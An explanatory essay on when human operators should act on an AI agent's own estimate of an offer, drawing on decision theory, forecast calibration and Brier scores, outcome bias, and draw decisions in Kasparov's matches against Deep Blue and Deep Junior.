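# When operators should defer to an AI agent's own assessment of an offer

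## What has to be decided when an offer arrives

An AI agent that plays a game, pursues a lawsuit or negotiates a purchase for someone will sometimes receive an offer that would end the matter at once. Somebody then has to choose between the offer and whatever would follow a refusal. The agent can usually estimate what would follow, and a person can usually act on that estimate or disregard it. Whether the person should follow the agent depends partly on how good the estimate is and partly on what the person wants to achieve.

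Much the same situation arises in different settings. A chess program is slightly behind in a long game when its opponent offers a draw. A small company uses an AI system to run its claim against a former contractor, and the contractor offers 60,000 to settle before trial. A purchasing agent has spent a morning negotiating with a packaging supplier, who offers a price of 50 a case.

The *principal* is the person or organisation whose interests are at stake in the offer, such as the company with the claim. The *operator* is the person who runs the agent and can overrule it. One person often fills both roles. A lawyer who runs the software for a client, however, is only an operator, as was the IBM team that had to answer a draw offer to its chess computer Deep Blue in 1996. The agent's *self-assessment* is its own estimate of its prospects, such as a win probability or an expected award. The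 terms *deference* and *override* apply only when the operator's own judgment differs from that assessment. Deference means acting on the assessment anyway, and an override is a decision against what it implies.

For decisions about offers, the agent's self-assessment has to be about how the whole matter will end. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence as the probability that the entire task succeeds, given everything that has happened so far. The paper rejects using the probability that the current step is correct, because a long task usually allows several correct steps at any point. A chess program can be certain of its best move in a lost position, but that certainty doesn't help decide whether to accept a draw.

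### The accept-or-refuse rule

The *continuation value* is what the principal can expect, net of costs, from refusing the offer and continuing to play, litigate or bargain. The basic rule is to accept an offer worth more than the continuation value and refuse one worth less.

In chess, a short calculation can decide whether to accept a draw offer. Under the laws of the international federation, FIDE, a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Suppose the program estimates that it would win 25% of the time from the present position, draw 45% and lose 30%. The position is then worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.475 points, which is less than the 0.5 for a draw, so the operator should accept. Some engines print these probabilities directly. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), a note by the developers of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, gives a sample output of 39.5% wins, 32.4% draws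 and 28.1% losses. That position is worth 0.557 points, so the operator should decline a draw and play on.

For the lawsuit, suppose the agent estimates a 40% chance of winning, an award of 200,000 and further costs of 15,000. The continuation value is 0.4 × 200,000 − 15,000 = 65,000, so the company should refuse the 60,000 and accept anything above 65,000. Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) describe a rational litigant in the same terms in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, a study of California cases in which settlement talks failed. The litigant weighs the proposal against the likely trial outcome and adjusts for lawyers' fees, court costs and possible delays and appeals.

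*Settlement Out of Court*, Danzon and Lillard's study of medical malpractice claims, models the plaintiff's minimum as the expected award minus litigation costs and the defendant's maximum as the expected award plus litigation costs. If the contractor shares the 40% estimate and also faces 15,000 in costs, it gains by settling for anything up to 95,000. It may therefore respond to a refusal with a better offer instead of going to trial, and a careful estimate of the continuation value includes that chance.

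QuantEcon's online lecture *Job Search I* explains the job search model that economists use for a series of offers. A worker receives wage offers one at a time and can either accept the current one or wait for another. The value of waiting is the income received meanwhile plus the discounted average value of the offers that may come next, assuming the worker also chooses well when they arrive. This calculation gives a cut-off, called the reservation wage, and the worker should accept an offer if and only if it exceeds that wage.

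A buyer has a reservation price instead, and it can depend on whether the offer stays open after a refusal. Suppose a second packaging supplier would quote 46 or 54 a case with equal probability, and the delay would cost 1 a case. If the first supplier's offer of 50 lapses on refusal, asking the second supplier leads to an average cost of 51, so the buyer should take the 50. If the offer stays open while the agent asks, the buyer pays either 46 or 50, which averages 49 with the delay, so the agent should ask. In chess, FIDE's *Article 9* says that a player cannot withdraw a draw offer, which stands until the opponent accepts it, rejects it aloud or touches a piece with the intention of moving it, or until the game ends in some other way.

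When an offer is close to the continuation value, a small error in the estimate can change whether the offer should be accepted. Lowering the company's chance of winning from 40% to 35% lowers its cut-off from 65,000 to 55,000, which makes 60,000 acceptable. Such an error also does little harm, since a company that wrongly takes 60,000 instead of a prospect worth 65,000 loses 5,000 on average. Who decides matters most when the operator's and the agent's estimates are far apart and the offer falls between them.

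### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An operator cannot check a forecast of 40% against a single claim, because the claim will either succeed or fail. The operator needs a record of many forecasts and their results, and those forecasts can be good or bad in two separate ways.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the cases it gives a 70% chance come true. DeGroot and Fienberg note in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983) that an observer can take a well-calibrated forecaster's predictions at face value. *Discrimination* is how well the estimates separate the cases that succeed from those that fail. The invented record below shows why an operator needs both. Three agents assess the same twenty claims, each of which costs 15,000 to pursue and is worth 200,000 if it succeeds. Eight of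 the twenty succeed. The defendant offers 80,000 on every claim, and the operator accepts or rejects the offer according to the agent's estimate.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the ten stronger claims (seven succeed) | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Forecast for the ten weaker claims (one succeeds) | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Calibrated | yes | yes | no |
| Separates strong claims from weak | no | yes | yes |
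| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Offers accepted | all twenty | the ten on weaker claims | none |
| Total received, net of costs | 1,600,000 | 2,050,000 | 1,300,000 |

Agent A always states the base rate, the share of all claims that succeed. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster "well-calibrated but clearly useless" once the base rate is known. Agent A values every claim at 65,000, which doesn't help the operator choose which offers to take. The operator sells the ten strong claims for 80,000 each, although each is worth 125,000. Agent C ranks the claims exactly as Agent B does, but it overestimates their value and puts even the weak claims at 85,000. The operator therefore refuses every offer and does worse than with Agent A.

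Agent C's fault is easier for an operator to repair than Agent A's. With a long enough record, the operator can read Agent C's 95% as 70% and its 50% as 10%, which gives the same forecasts as Agent B. Relabelling doesn't help with Agent A because its forecasts are all alike.

The *Brier score* combines both qualities in one number. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for rain forecasts, and *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) applies the modern form to an AI agent's stated chance of completing a task:

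Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast for case i, yᵢ is 1 if the case succeeded and 0 if it failed, and N is the number of cases. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The original version, in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), also counts the error on the opposite outcome, which doubles every score. On that scale, Brier's ten sample forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

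DeGroot and Fienberg list Brier's rule among the strictly proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they actually hold. They also prove that every such score splits into a calibration part and a part they call refinement, which for calibrated forecasters corresponds to discrimination. In the table, the 0.11 difference between Agents B and C comes entirely from miscalibration, and the 0.09 difference between Agents A and B comes from not telling the claims apart.

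Researchers often report discrimination separately as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Agent A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Agents B and C both score 0.81.

Real agents can fail on both measures at once. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents how likely a proposed software fix was to work. Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but only 22% of the fixes worked, and the agents' AUROC was 0.51. These were programming tasks that involved no offers, so the figures do not transfer directly to lawsuits or prices. But an error of that size in the company's lawsuit would make a claim worth 29,000 appear to be worth 139,000.

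A settlement estimate also depends on a forecast of the award, here 200,000, and not only on the probability of winning. A good record of predicting who wins is not evidence that the award forecast is accurate.

### Doubting the estimate and wanting something else

An operator who wants to take the 60,000 when the agent's figures favour refusal may be disputing either the agent's estimate or its aim, and each dispute needs different evidence to justify an override. An operator who disputes the estimate might have learned that the main witness will not testify, and so put the chance of winning at 30%. That lowers the continuation value to 45,000 and makes the offer attractive. An operator who disputes the aim might accept every figure the agent gives and still want the money, because the company has wages to pay next month and cannot risk a 60% chance of ending 15,000 worse off. The agent's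 figure is an average over the possible outcomes, and this company needs to avoid the bad one.

Facts and track records can settle a dispute about the estimate. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) reports a study in which nineteen people played the operator of a planning agent. They held notes on current facts, answered the agent's questions, and accepted or rejected its plans. The paper observes that when a rejection states the missing fact, the agent can repair its plan without asking. The tasks involved plans rather than offers, but the company can do the same. It can tell the agent about the loss of the witness, ask for a new estimate, and only then decide whether a disagreement remains.

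An estimate may also rest on conditions that do not hold. According to the documentation for Stockfish, another leading chess engine, its win and draw probabilities come from fast games against an equally strong opponent, and the true chances depend on the opponent and the time control. An operator whose program faces a much weaker player has good reason to think a position is worth more than the stated 0.475.

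A calibration record cannot settle a dispute about the aim. A chess player who needs half a point to win a match should usually take a draw even in a position worth an expected 0.557 points, however accurate the engine is. Kiser and colleagues cite earlier research by Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud, which found that the two sides in a lawsuit value each possible outcome differently and that plaintiffs are usually more risk-averse than defendants.

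A fuller report from the agent can narrow this kind of disagreement. Until July 2019, Leela Chess Zero counted a draw as half a win and produced a single expected score. A position with 5% wins, 90% draws and 5% losses therefore scored 0.5, the same as one with 40% wins, 20% draws and 40% losses. A player who must avoid defeat would treat the two positions very differently, and the separate probabilities that Leela introduced show the difference. Its developers illustrate this with two drawn games from a computer championship. In one, Leela's draw probability stayed below 50% until move 50, although Stockfish had rated the position as completely equal since move 22. In the other, Leela's probabilities pointed to a draw from early on.

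To tell whether the dispute is over aims or over the estimate, it helps to ask whether the operator would still take the 60,000 if the agent's figures were proven exactly right. If so, the operator has a different aim from the agent, and the next question is whether the principal shares it. If not, the operator doubts the estimate and should be able to point to a fact, a mismatch of conditions or a poor record. An operator who can point to none of these may be showing algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when one knows it is more accurate than one's own judgment.

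### Why a bad result does not prove a bad decision

Suppose the company refuses the 60,000, goes to trial and loses. It is 15,000 down when it could have had 60,000. If the 40% chance of winning was accurate, a correct refusal ends this way six times in ten. Kiser and colleagues define a "decision error" as the rejection of a settlement that would have been the same as or better than the eventual award, and by that definition the company erred. The definition measures what refusals cost after the fact, but it does not separate poor judgment from bad luck in a single case.

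People find that separation hard to make. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked forty students to rate the thinking behind a choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. The students knew the odds and were told to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled the result. When the man in the story gambled and won, the average rating was 7.5. When he made the same gamble and lost, it was −6.5. The result of the option he gave up also affected the ratings. When he took the certain $200, the average was 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid. His position resembles that of an operator who accepts a settlement and later hears how a similar case went at trial.

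In another experiment, on medical decisions, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the twenty participants afterwards whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said it should not, but those seven had still rated successful decisions higher. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected the ratings. None of these participants was judging an AI agent's advice, but the bias concerns how people review any risky choice, so an operator who looks back on a lost trial is probably prone to it.

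Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is fair evidence when the reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew, and that a run of similar cases can correct a mistaken probability. How much a run can reveal depends on the probabilities the agent stated. A loss on a claim given 40% is unremarkable, but Agent C gave 95% to ten claims and three of them failed. If the 95% had been accurate and the claims independent, three or more failures in ten would happen only about 1% of the time, so an operator who saw that record would have good reason to stop taking the agent's figures at face value.

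## Draw offers in chess matches between people and computers

In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a six-game match in Philadelphia against Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer that examined about 100 million positions a second. The winner would receive $400,000 and the loser $100,000. Deep Blue won the first game, Kasparov won the second, and the next two were draws, leaving the match tied 2–2. After 23 moves of the fifth game, Kasparov offered a draw, and the IBM team had to decide whether to accept the half point or let Deep Blue play on.

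### The refusal in game 5

The fullest account is Chabris's magazine article *The Last Human Champion?*, published that July. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, was making its moves at the board. He telephoned his colleagues for advice, and the pause lasted so long that spectators in a nearby auditorium, who knew nothing of the offer, thought the computer might have crashed. Deep Blue rated the position as slightly better for Kasparov, but after much debate the team refused the draw. The computer then made a series of weak moves, left its king exposed and lost. Kasparov also won the last game and took the match 4–2.

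On this account, the refusal overrode Deep Blue's own evaluation. Against an equal opponent, a position slightly worse than even is worth slightly less than the half point from a draw, so the evaluation implied accepting. Other accounts describe the position as closer to even. In the lecture *Master Preparation II*, Epshteyn, a university chess coach, says Deep Blue rated the position as roughly equal. Chung-Jen Tan, the manager of the IBM team, said afterwards that nothing at move 23 showed which side had the advantage. If the evaluation was that close to zero, neither accepting nor refusing would have gone much against it.

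Reports of the team's motives differ too. According to The Independent's *Kasparov beats Blues*, the operators declined on the advice of their consultant, the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin. In an Associated Press story published in the Los Angeles Times as *Kasparov Wins, Clinches a Tie Against Machine* (1996), the team said it wanted to test how the machine would react. Kasparov joked that he had to praise the scientists for continuing the experiment. Chabris also thinks the wish to experiment decided the debate. IBM had presented the match as research, partly because it feared a backlash if the computer won. The developers could also rarely predict how Deep Blue would play a given position. Both explanations could be true, since Benjamin may have favoured playing on for chess reasons while his colleagues wanted to see what would happen.

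Three weeks later the team discussed the decision with Scientific American. In Horgan's transcript, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, the programmer Joseph Hoane called the refusal the only human error of the match. His colleague Murray Campbell disagreed, pointing out that Deep Blue never accepted draws and that the rules left the choice to the team. He added that a side that isn't losing to a world champion might as well play on. Tan believed that Kasparov had offered the draw because he saw no chance of winning and hoped to do better in the next game. Hoane gave a different kind of reason, that grandmasters don't play their best unless money is at stake. Campbell also remarked, "If we'd won everybody would have said we were brilliant," which describes outcome bias fairly well.

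Campbell and Tan disputed the estimate, since both thought the position worth playing on. The wish to experiment concerned IBM's aim in playing. If IBM mainly wanted to learn about its machine, it had to judge whether what it would learn by playing on was worth giving up the half point, and no evaluation of the board could settle that. Chabris gives a reason to think it was not worth it, which is that practice games with Benjamin had already revealed more possible improvements than the team had time to make. Hoane's remark is the best answer to Chabris, because practice games could not reproduce a world champion playing for $400,000.

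The operators also had information that Deep Blue's evaluation left out. Kasparov was short of time, which had nearly made him lose the previous game and which he later gave as one reason for his offer, so the position was worth more to Deep Blue than the board alone suggested. However, the machine's known weaknesses reduced that value. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) lists several faults common to programs of the period, including poor play in quiet positions, where many small mistakes can add up. Epshteyn thinks Deep Blue lost game 5 because it underestimated the danger of a kingside pawn majority.

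### Two earlier offers in the same match

Kasparov had also offered draws in the two previous games. In game 3, he made the offer after his 39th move and the programmers agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man and Machine Agree to a Draw in Chess Match*.

In game 4, Deep Blue's team refused Kasparov's draw offer. *Chipping Away At ‘Deep Blue’*, an Associated Press report in The Spokesman-Review, puts the offer after move 41. Kasparov had just had to rush six moves in 13 minutes, while the computer had 38 minutes for its own six. The game record in Prince (1996), *Kasparov / Deep Blue Match*, shows that he gave up a rook for a knight and a pawn on his next move. This is probably the "perceptive sacrifice" that, in Chabris's account, saved him after the advantage had shifted to Deep Blue. Campbell offered a draw after move 50, and Kasparov accepted.

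The team still got its half point in game 4, so refusing the draw did no harm, and it may well have been right. If Deep Blue did have the better position, playing on gave it a chance to win. Two days later, the team lost half a point because it was again willing to play on.

### Deep Junior in 2003

Seven years later Kasparov played six games in New York against Deep Junior, a program by Amir Ban and Shay Bushinsky. The score was 2.5–2.5 before the last game. On move 23 Kasparov gave up a rook for a knight and a pawn, and then offered a draw. In ChessBase's interview *Kasparov knows more about Deep Junior than we do* (2003), Bushinsky says he refused because the program's evaluation was positive, meaning that it favoured Deep Junior. A few moves later the Deep Junior team offered a draw, and Kasparov accepted.

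Sources disagree about how many moves passed between Kasparov's draw offer and the eventual draw. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Man vs. Machine series ends 3-3* reports that Kasparov offered a draw at move 23 and Deep Junior offered one five moves later. FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) reports that the team agreed to a draw two moves after declining one. The game record in the FIDE report ends with Deep Junior's 28th move, which supports the newspaper's count if Kasparov made his offer together with the sacrifice. But FIDE places the offer "soon after the sacrifice", and an offer around move 26 would be consistent with two moves.

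The team's reason for changing its mind is clearer. Bushinsky recalls that Boris Alterman, the grandmaster who advised the programmers, thought Kasparov had regrouped his pieces impressively. *Kasparov* (2003), an online history of the match, adds that Ban's notes on the game show the computer had little influence on decisions about draws. The refusal thus followed the program's estimate, while the later offer seems to have rested largely on human judgement.

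Kasparov's reasons had as much to do with his opponent as with the position on the board. In FIDE's *Garry Kasparov Post Match Press Conference* (2003), he said that he would have played on from the final position against any human player. He thought that a longer game against a program only raised the chance that he would blunder, and his main aim that day was not to lose. A win would have earned him another $300,000, according to the Lawrence Journal-World.

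The team had also played on in game 4, which ended in a draw at move 61. Someone in Kasparov's camp complained that the programmers were torturing him in a clearly drawn position. Bushinsky answered that the computer showed a very positive evaluation. He said that he and Ban might have known better, but that it would have been a disservice to make the program take a draw.

### Kasparov's radius and Bushinsky's reply

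Kasparov proposed taking the decision away from the programmers. By Bushinsky's account, the machine would have to accept a draw whenever its evaluation was within an agreed distance of even. An arbiter could check this from the machine's display, and the programmers could not make a tired opponent play on in a level position.

The rule as Bushinsky describes it binds only the machine, which gives the human player a valuable option. He can offer a draw and be sure of getting it when his position is slightly worse but inside the radius, and play on when it is slightly better. A fairer version would bind both sides, but then the human player would have to accept draws based on the machine's estimate of the position.

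Bushinsky also objected that a radius doesn't depend on who is leading the match or how complex the position is. Complexity matters because an evaluation near zero is more trustworthy in a simple endgame than in a complicated middlegame, where one missed move can decide the result.

The effect of the match score in game 5 of 1996 can be calculated by counting a won match as 1, a tied match as 0.5 and a lost match as 0. Suppose Deep Blue had a 10% chance of winning the last game, in which Kasparov would have the white pieces, a 40% chance of drawing it and a 50% chance of losing it. If Deep Blue won game 5, it would lead 3–2 and would still tie the match if it lost game 6, so its expected result would be 0.75. After a draw in game 5, its expected result would be 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.30. After a loss, it would be 0.05, because Deep Blue would have to win game 6 just to tie the match.

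Now suppose that the position in game 5 was like the one valued earlier at 0.475 points, with a 25% chance of a win, 45% of a draw and 30% of a loss. On points alone a draw is better. For the match, however, playing on is worth

0.25 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.3375

which is more than the 0.30 from a draw. In general, if *w* and *l* are the chances of winning and losing the last game, refusal is better when

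P(win now) × (1 − *w*) > P(loss now) × (1 − *l*)

A side that expects to do badly in the last game has a reason to gamble in the one before, and its opponent has a reason to offer a draw. Dan Heisman, a chess master who spoke to the Associated Press that day, guessed that Kasparov was content to go home with an even position and win the next day. The percentages in this example are invented, and the team did not include this argument in its explanations to Horgan. But the example shows that a rule based on a radius around zero can give the wrong answer even when the evaluation is exact.

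Bushinsky did not want the machine to decide for itself either. He said it would refuse every draw offer unless its evaluation were about −1.50 or worse. The game would then last another four or five hours, the human player would tire, the computer would win and people would be angry. Refusing at a small disadvantage may be correct, because a machine that never tires has better chances in a long game than the position alone indicates. But besides winning, Bushinsky cared about how the match looked and about treating his opponent decently. The −1.50 threshold is a design choice, and a programmer could set it anywhere.

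### What the rules let the operator do

FIDE's *Playing Rules for Computers* treats the operator as "the computer's player", whose ordinary work is clerical. The operator keys in the opponent's moves, plays the computer's replies on the board and writes both down. If time is short, the operator may select a faster rate of play, but may not force the computer to move. Three clauses then divide the authority between person and machine:

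- Clause 3.1 requires the operator to obey each instruction of the computer.
- Clause 3.2 lets the operator accept or refuse a draw offer from the opponent. The operator may also resign for the computer if the opponent suggests it. Before either decision the operator may consult one person, whom the arbiter has accepted in advance, in the arbiter's presence.
- Clause 3.3 lets the operator offer a draw, or claim one by repetition of moves, only if the computer so instructs.

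The operator therefore answers draw offers, but only the computer can make one. This arrangement suited programs such as Deep Blue, which had no means of accepting a draw. The rules would be less clear if a program displayed an instruction to decline, because clause 3.1 seems to require the operator to obey it, while clause 3.2 gives the operator a free choice.

The 1996 match seems to have had looser rules. A copy of the rules for a Deep Blue match, posted on the Computer Chess Club forum, allows the operator to offer a draw, accept one or resign "with or without consulting Deep Blue". It lets the Association for Computing Machinery, which sponsored the Philadelphia match, choose the arbiter, so these are probably the 1996 rules. They would explain how Campbell could offer a draw in game 4 even though, as he said, the team made such decisions itself. Under FIDE's clause 3.3, he would have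 needed an instruction from Deep Blue. Hsu's call to the whole team in game 5 would also have exceeded FIDE's limit of one adviser.

The position is less certain for 2003. FIDE and the International Computer Games Association sanctioned the match, but that does not establish that FIDE's general rules for computers applied. Alterman could have been the one adviser allowed under clause 3.2, but the team could also consult him while he used Deep Junior on a second machine, which the clause does not provide for. If the programmers made the final offer on their own initiative, clause 3.3 would have forbidden it.

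Another set of match rules, summarised in ChessBase's *Man vs Computer*, requires the operator to be essentially passive and to have no influence on the outcome, but lets the operator accept or reject draw offers after consulting team members named in advance. These provisions are hard to reconcile, because accepting a draw offer settles the outcome.

### Five offers and three refusals

Walsh reported in *Kasparov draws again* that Deep Blue's side immediately accepted Kasparov's draw offer in the third game of the 1997 rematch. That makes five of his offers in three matches.

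| Game | Kasparov's offer | Answer | Points for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, game 3 | after move 39 | accepted | 0.5 |
| 1996, game 4 | after move 41 | refused | 0.5 |
| 1996, game 5 | move 23 | refused | 0 |
| 1997, game 3 | during the game | accepted | 0.5 |
| 2003, game 6 | move 23 or soon after | refused | 0.5 |

The three refusals earned one point where acceptance would have earned 1.5, which is very weak evidence against refusing. Suppose that each refused position favoured the machine, with a 30% chance of a win, 45% of a draw and 25% of a loss. Each would then be worth 0.525 points on average and refusal would be correct, yet three such games would still earn one point or less about 31% of the time. The difference between 0.525 and the 0.5 from a draw would reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, only after nearly 900 games.

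The two accepted offers add nothing to the comparison, because nobody knows how those games would have ended. The refusals were not a random sample, because the teams chose which positions to keep playing. The cases do show that many considerations entered the decision, including the opponent's clock, the machine's blind spots, the match score, the wish to learn and how accepting or refusing would look.

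They also come from a period when the operators' advisers could match the machine's judgement. In a foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, Vladimir Kramnik, a later world champion, estimates that people and computers were close in strength for 10 to 15 years, and that by about 2010 people had no chance. Benjamin and Alterman could reasonably doubt a program's evaluation, but a grandmaster today has much less reason to doubt an engine's. The operator may still have information about the match and the opponent that the engine lacks.

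### From pawns to expected scores

No machine in these matches is recorded as having given its operators a probability. Chess programs of the time rated positions in pawns, so +1.00 meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. Hsu told Spicer (2005), in *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu*, that Deep Blue's evaluation combined about 3,000 terms for material, king safety and other features. In the last game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue was two points behind in material, but its evaluation was one point in its favor because the danger to Kasparov's king counted for three points.

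The programmers adjusted many of the weights by hand, with uneven results. Before one match, they raised the king safety terms so far that they hit their maximum value, and the machine could no longer distinguish a very bad king position from an extremely bad one.

An evaluation such as +0.50 is good for comparing moves. If the programmers had doubled every evaluation, Deep Blue would still have ranked the moves in the same order, so ordinary play doesn't show whether +0.50 corresponds to any particular chance of winning. To find out, someone has to collect evaluations of many positions, count how the games ended and fit a curve to the results.

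The developers of Stockfish do this with games that the engine plays against itself. Their model has the form

W(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^((*a* − *x*)/*b*))

where W is the chance of winning, *x* is the evaluation, *a* is the evaluation at which that chance reaches 50%, and *b* controls how gradually it rises. The chance of losing is W(−*x*), and the remainder is the chance of a draw. Since version 15.1, released in 2022, the developers have scaled the engine's evaluations so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, which sets *a* at 1. The steepness varies with the stage of the game. With *b* at 0.2, a value chosen here for illustration, the model gives these figures:

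| Evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.1% | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0.46 |
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.50 |
| +0.50 | 7.6% | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| +1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| +1.50 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.96 |

Against an equal opponent, the expected score is above one half whenever the evaluation is above zero. An operator who cares only about points in the present game therefore needs only the sign of the evaluation to answer a draw offer. The size of the evaluation shows how much the answer matters. Taking a draw at +0.50 gives up about 0.04 points, and taking one at +1.00 gives up 0.25. Under Kasparov's rule, such an engine would therefore lose little with a radius of half a pawn, but could lose a quarter of a point in one game with a radius of a full pawn. The losses would have been different for Deep Junior in 2003, and nobody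 could know them without a similar curve for that program. Setting the radius in expected score instead of pawns would avoid this problem.

The match calculation for game 5 needs separate chances of winning and losing, which an evaluation in pawns does not provide. Leela Chess Zero estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss directly, and Stockfish can calculate them from a fitted curve, but neither engine's estimates describe a game against a tired world champion.

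Chess programmers can easily test the threshold at which an engine accepts a draw by letting it play on from thousands of positions in which it would have accepted and counting the results. DeepMind did much the same to check the point at which its Go program AlphaGo Zero should resign. The operator of a litigation or purchasing agent cannot replay a lawsuit or negotiation, so they have to build a record from real cases, which arrive slowly and differ from one another.

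## Theory of when to follow an honest agent

An operator may have to decide how much weight to give an agent's valuation of an offer when the agent has only a short record. Theory can help if the agent reports what it really expects; agents that gain by sounding confident are a separate problem. The operator then has two imperfect estimates of the same continuation value, the agent's and their own, and must use them to make one decision.

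### Weighting each estimate by its precision

In the lawsuit against the contractor, suppose the agent estimates the continuation value at 65,000, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical size of its error) of 10,000. The operator estimates it at 90,000, with a standard deviation of 20,000. The contractor offers 75,000, which is worth accepting on the agent's estimate but not on the operator's.

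The standard method weights each estimate by its *precision*, which is one divided by the square of the standard deviation. In thousands, the agent's precision is 1/10² = 0.01 and the operator's is 1/20² = 0.0025. The agent therefore gets 0.01/0.0125 = 0.8 of the weight and the operator gets 0.2:

0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 90 = 70

The claim is worth about 70,000, so the operator should accept the 75,000, even though they would have refused it on their own judgment. Refusing would be right only if the operator's weight were above 0.4, which would require a standard deviation below about 12,000.

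The method assumes that neither estimate leans high or low on average and that their errors are independent. If so, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 8,900, lower than that of either estimate alone.

Combining the two estimates and simply deferring to the agent lead to different decisions only when the offer is between 65,000 and 70,000. Before seeing the agent's figure, the operator expects that letting the agent decide on the 75,000 offer is worth about 1,930 more than refusing outright. Waiting for the figure and combining it with their own is worth about 2,010 more than refusing. So when the agent is twice as accurate as the operator, the operator's opinion adds only about 80 on average.

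### When both rely on the same evidence

An operator who has read the same documents as the agent tends to make some of the same errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses an overlap coefficient to measure what share of the agent's evidence the operator already has. In the paper's model, evidence comes in many small pieces of equal value, so an operator with a quarter of the agent's precision has a quarter as many pieces.

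If the agent has none of the operator's pieces, the right combined value is 70,000, as before. If it has half of them, the operator's weight falls to 0.125 and the combined value to about 68,000. If it has all of them, the operator's estimate adds nothing and the best figure is the agent's 65,000. The operator should therefore refuse an offer of 67,000 in the first case and accept it in the last.

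People often treat two overlapping opinions as independent, a mistake known as correlation neglect. If the agent has all of the operator's evidence and the operator still uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 10,600, compared with 10,000 for the agent's alone, so the operator would have done better to defer. Amin and colleagues also find that a weak AI system's advice can make a better-informed person's decisions worse, because the person counts shared evidence twice.

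The model assumes that both sides interpret their evidence correctly. A lawyer who has read the same contract as the agent may notice that the agent misread a clause, and correcting that mistake is valuable even though the lawyer has no new evidence.

Averaging can also give the wrong answer when both estimates start from the same base rate. Suppose 40% of similar claims succeed. The agent studies the documents and raises its estimate to 60%, while the operator interviews a witness and independently reaches 60% too. The average is 60%, but each has found separate evidence in the claim's favour, and combining that evidence by Bayes' rule gives 77%. With an award of 200,000 and costs of 15,000, the claim is worth about 139,000, so the operator should refuse an offer of 120,000, even though either estimate alone would justify accepting it.

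Outside the model, people seem to use only part of the information in an AI system's prediction. In one experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), the AI predictions contained about 65% of the information value available for the task. The decisions of people who saw those predictions contained about 30%, compared with 15% for people who did not see them. The task did not involve offers, but the result is another reason to doubt that an operator who informally combines the agent's estimate with their own judgment will be more accurate than the estimate alone.

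### Principles of deference to an expert

Philosophers have asked what you must believe about an expert before it makes sense to adopt their opinions. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) distinguishes deferring to an adviser's information from deferring to their judgment, which is how they reason from that information. You treat an adviser as an *expert* when you defer to both and adopt their probability unchanged. With a *guru*, you defer only to their judgment and adopt the probability they would have if they also knew what you know.

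In Elga's example, a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, unaware that the listener has been seeding the clouds. The listener should believe whatever the forecaster would conclude on hearing about the seeding, rather than 5%. Similarly, an operator who has learned that a witness will not testify, when the agent doesn't know this, should adopt the assessment the agent would give if it knew.

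Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even to a guru. For example, if a weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, listeners should conclude that she had gone mad.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, look for a principle that also works for *modest* experts, who are unsure whether their own opinions deserve deference. They compare three:

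- *Reflection* requires adopting the expert's probabilities exactly. It fails for modest experts, because nobody can suppose that an adviser is the expert and also share the adviser's doubt about it.
- *New Reflection*, which they trace to Ned Hall, David Lewis and Elga, requires adopting the probabilities the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. This allows modesty but is too weak. It permits deference to an adviser who always gives 80% to whichever of two possibilities is false.
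- *Value* requires preferring, for every possible decision, to let the expert's opinions decide instead of one's own. Dorst and colleagues compare this to granting a power of attorney.

They prove that Value is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. Total Trust requires that if someone learns that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least some number, their own expectation of that quantity must be at least that number too.

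An operator with one offer to answer needs much less than this. The operator must expect the continuation value to average at least as much as the offer across the cases where the agent's estimate is above the offer, and no more than the offer across the cases where the estimate is below it. If both conditions hold, letting the agent decide is at least as good as any answer the operator could fix in advance.

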